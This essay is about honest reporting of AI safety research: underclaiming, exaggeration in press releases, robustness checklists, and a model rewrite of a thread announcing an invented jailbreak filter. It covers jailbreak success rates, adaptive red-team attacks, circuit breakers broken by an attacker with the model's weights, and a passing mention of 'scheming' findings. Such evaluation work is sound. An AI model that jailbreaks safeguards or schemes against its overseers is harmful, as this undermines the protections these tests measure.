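Norms against hype can also lead people to claim too little. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, criticises researchers in his own field, language technology, for implying that the best current systems are much less capable than they are.

One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who altered reading-comprehension tests in a way that fooled models but not people. The best model they tested scored 81 on the original version and 39 on the altered one. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the altered version, which cut the error in half, but later papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None looked at a model released after the summer of 2019, so a reader of that literature would have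 been comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

Some test sets cause a similar problem by design. Their makers ask people to write questions that a chosen model gets wrong, and keep only the ones that succeed. That model then scores close to zero however good it is, so the score doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary use. Screenshots of successful jailbreaks have the same problem, because people rarely post the attempts that failed.

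Bowman thinks underclaiming is dangerous because it makes researchers less credible. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to believe researchers who insist that it doesn't, and may then ignore their warnings about real harms. People who underestimate today's systems will also prepare badly for more capable ones.

His remedy is that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. He applies this rule only to failures because developers try to preserve a model's successes in the next model and eliminate its failures.

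The rule suits attack announcements well, except that in security a test designed to trick the model is the right kind of test, because real attackers will also try to trick it. Readers still need to know that the test was designed this way, so that they don't mistake a worst case for a typical rate. The 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers in 2024 would have misled fewer people if everyone who mentioned it had added that the attacker needed a copy of the model's weights.

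Bowman's explanation of the problem is less convincing than his remedy. He presents underclaiming largely as an overreaction to hype, but in one of his examples, researchers cite a supposed limit of language models to motivate their new training technique. Making older systems look bad is a way to promote a new one, and a general call for modesty wouldn't stop it.

Trusting a broken defence is often more harmful than distrusting a sound one, since it may lead someone to release a dangerous system rather than just lose a layer of protection. But exaggerated reports of failure also do harm. Users lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, partly, it seems, because of a report whose seriousness is still disputed.

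### What press releases do to the news

Health news offers the best evidence on whether careful wording is kept when research is retold. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. A statement counted as exaggerated if it claimed more than the original paper. Between 33% and 40% of the press releases contained exaggeration, depending on whether the statement gave advice, turned a correlation into a cause, or applied an animal study to people.

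Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table combines both studies. "Covered" means at least one news story followed the press release.

| Exaggeration | Press releases from | News exaggerated, if the release was | News exaggerated, if it wasn't | Exaggerated releases covered | Other releases covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 58% | 17% | 59% | 52% |
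| Advice | 2014–15 | 49% | 60% | 57% | 45% |
| Correlation as cause | 2011 | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
| Correlation as cause | 2014–15 | 82% | 16% | 57% | 56% |
| Animals to people | 2011 | 86% | 10% | 50% | 43% |
| Animals to people | 2014–15 | 72% | 9% | 44% | 35% |

Apart from advice, where the link disappeared in the second study, journalists mostly exaggerated when the press release had done so first. (Sumner and colleagues also give the link for animal studies as an odds ratio of 56. That is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that exaggeration was 56 times as likely, when 86% is only about nine times 10%.)

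Neither team found significant evidence that exaggeration increases coverage. But all six differences in the table point towards a small gain, and Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. The gain may therefore be real, though smaller than many press officers assume. Caveats did not appear to reduce coverage. In the first study, 69% of releases with a caveat about causation got coverage, compared with 51% of those without one, though few releases had caveats.

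None of this proves that the press release causes the exaggeration, since some findings may be easier to exaggerate. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. Some releases had their headlines and main claims adjusted to fit the evidence, some gained an explicit statement about what the study could show about cause, some got both changes and some got neither. News stories tended to follow the more careful wording, and the careful releases did not seem to get less coverage. But press offices also adopted cautious wording in releases that were supposed to stay unchanged, which made the groups harder to compare. The clearest differences come from sorting releases by what they actually contained, so that evidence is also correlational.

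Some evidence suggests that institutions can change their habits. The share of relevant press releases that exaggerated what animal research shows about people fell from 36% in 2011 to 21% in 2014–15, and Bratton and colleagues suggest that a public commitment to openness about animal research may have caused the drop. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports a fall in causal overstatement.

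The finding most likely to apply to threads is that people who retell a result copy the wording they receive, as news sites did with OpenAI's "covert actions" and "scheming". The finding about coverage is less certain to apply, because a journalist decides whether a press release is worth a story and may value a caveat, while a thread's reach depends on thousands of people who each give it a second or two. Nobody appears to have tested careful and exaggerated versions of the same AI safety thread.

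The health studies also measure accuracy by agreement with the paper, which is a poor standard for defences. A thread could repeat the circuit breakers abstract word for word and still overstate how well the method withstood image attacks.

### Advice on preprints, and a checklist for evaluations

Advice for individual authors is easier to find than rules. Veysey, in *Science Communication*, gives seven tips from running the social media accounts of eLife, a life sciences journal. She tells authors to label a preprint as a preprint, say whether anyone has reviewed it, explain its limitations and mark speculation as such. She prefers "this suggests" to "this shows". She also recommends opening with a hook, such as a surprising finding or a compelling statistic.

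For a defence, the compelling statistic will usually be a headline multiplier, so the hook can undo the rest of the advice. Softer verbs may not help much. Bratton and colleagues cite research in which readers did not consistently distinguish "might increase", "is linked to" and "is associated with". If readers miss those differences, they may well miss the one between "shows" and "suggests". A label about peer review helps in biology, where many readers don't know what a preprint is, but for defences it matters less than whether anyone has tested the method by attacking it. Veysey suggests quoting critical reviews in the post itself, which would also work well for defences, since a team could quote people who have attacked its method.

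The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) covers the evidence behind the post. It recommends that researchers state a precise threat model, attack their own defence adaptively, release code and trained models, report accuracy without an attack, and describe their attacks in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also recommends sanity checks that would have exposed several of the failures between 2018 and 2020 before they were published.

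However, authors can satisfy every item on the checklist and still be wrong, because an adaptive test may be too weak, as many were in 2020. A checklist exposes missing tests better than weak ones. Most people who see the thread will also never open the paper that contains the checklist.

The changes the CVPR conference lists for 2026 cover compute use, external links, hidden instructions to AI reviewers and a new track for incremental work, but not the accuracy of public claims.

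### A thread rewritten

The following thread about Turnstile, an invented defence, is typical of the short kind:

> New preprint: Turnstile makes language models 40 times harder to jailbreak! Code and paper below.

The ratio is correct, since attack success fell from 60% to 1.5%. But those figures come from replaying 400 old jailbreaks. The team could have written this instead:

> (1) Our new preprint, not yet reviewed, tests Turnstile, a filter against jailbreaks. It cut the success rate of 400 old attacks from 60% to 1.5%. Two outsiders who knew how it worked still got past it on 22% of our test requests in 40 hours, compared with 96% in 2 hours with no filter. (2) We assume the attacker can only type text, but knows how the filter works and can try as often as they like. We tested one open model with 8 billion parameters. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 3% to 5%. (3) We claim that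 a skilled attacker needs more than 10 hours to get past Turnstile on half of our 50 test requests. Anyone who does it faster, using text alone, will refute this claim. The code is below. (4) The Lockpick Open, a two-week public contest, will include Turnstile in March. We think there is a 30% chance that no entrant will get past it on half or more of the requests. (5) If anybody breaks it or finds a mistake, we'll post the correction in this thread and add it to the abstract.

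The first post includes the result of the adaptive attack because many people will read no further. Under that attack, the attack success rate fell by a factor of about four instead of 40, although the outsiders also had to work 20 times as long. Readers can now see the useful and probably true result that Turnstile slows attackers down but doesn't stop them.

The claim in the third post is narrow enough for a stranger to refute in a day or two. The forecast in the fourth is deliberately separate, because a contest with hundreds of entrants is a much harsher test than two people with 20 hours each. The record of earlier defences hardly justifies a forecast above 30%, though that figure may look strange in an announcement. The forecast also gives outsiders something to score, as Fabien Roger's predictions about circuit breakers did. If Turnstile fails in the contest, the team's Brier score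 for that forecast is 0.09, whereas a team that had said 90% would get 0.81. One forecast can't show whether a team is well calibrated, but if a well-calibrated team gives ten defences a 30% chance each, about three should survive. Someone outside the team has to run the test, because the team could choose an easy one.

The promise in the last post is easy to make and matters most if the defence fails. CVPR has published errata since 2015, but in a separate section of its proceedings that readers of the original paper may never see. Anthropic did better in 2025 when it added the successful jailbreaks to the post announcing its classifiers. Even so, a correction in the thread won't reach people who saw only a screenshot.

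The longer version has 176 words and the original has 15, but most of the time and money goes into getting the facts to put in it. At $150 an hour, the outsiders' 42 hours would cost $6,300, a trivial amount for an AI company but a serious expense for two graduate students. A team that can't pay could still write "nobody outside our group has attacked this yet", which is free and helps readers nearly as much in judging how far to trust the 1.5%.

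The loss of reach is harder to predict. The press-release studies suggest it might be small, but "40 times" is easier to repeat than anything in the second version, and an influencer who reposts the work may add that figure back.

Competition for credit is probably the biggest obstacle. If a rival team announces a similar filter as "40 times harder to jailbreak" on the same day, Turnstile's 22% will look like the worse result, even if the rival's filter would do no better against the same two outsiders. A reviewer might also quote the 30% forecast as a reason to reject the paper. Candor therefore puts a team at a disadvantage unless every team is required to be candid.

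A conference could improve public claims about safety results without policing anyone's posts. It could follow the example of CVPR's new form for reporting compute use. Reviewers never see that form, it has no effect on acceptance, and the most transparent entries can win an award. On a similar form for defences, researchers could state who attacked their method, for how long, and how likely they think it is to survive a named test. The conference could publish these answers next to each accepted paper, so readers would also see the answers about rival defences.
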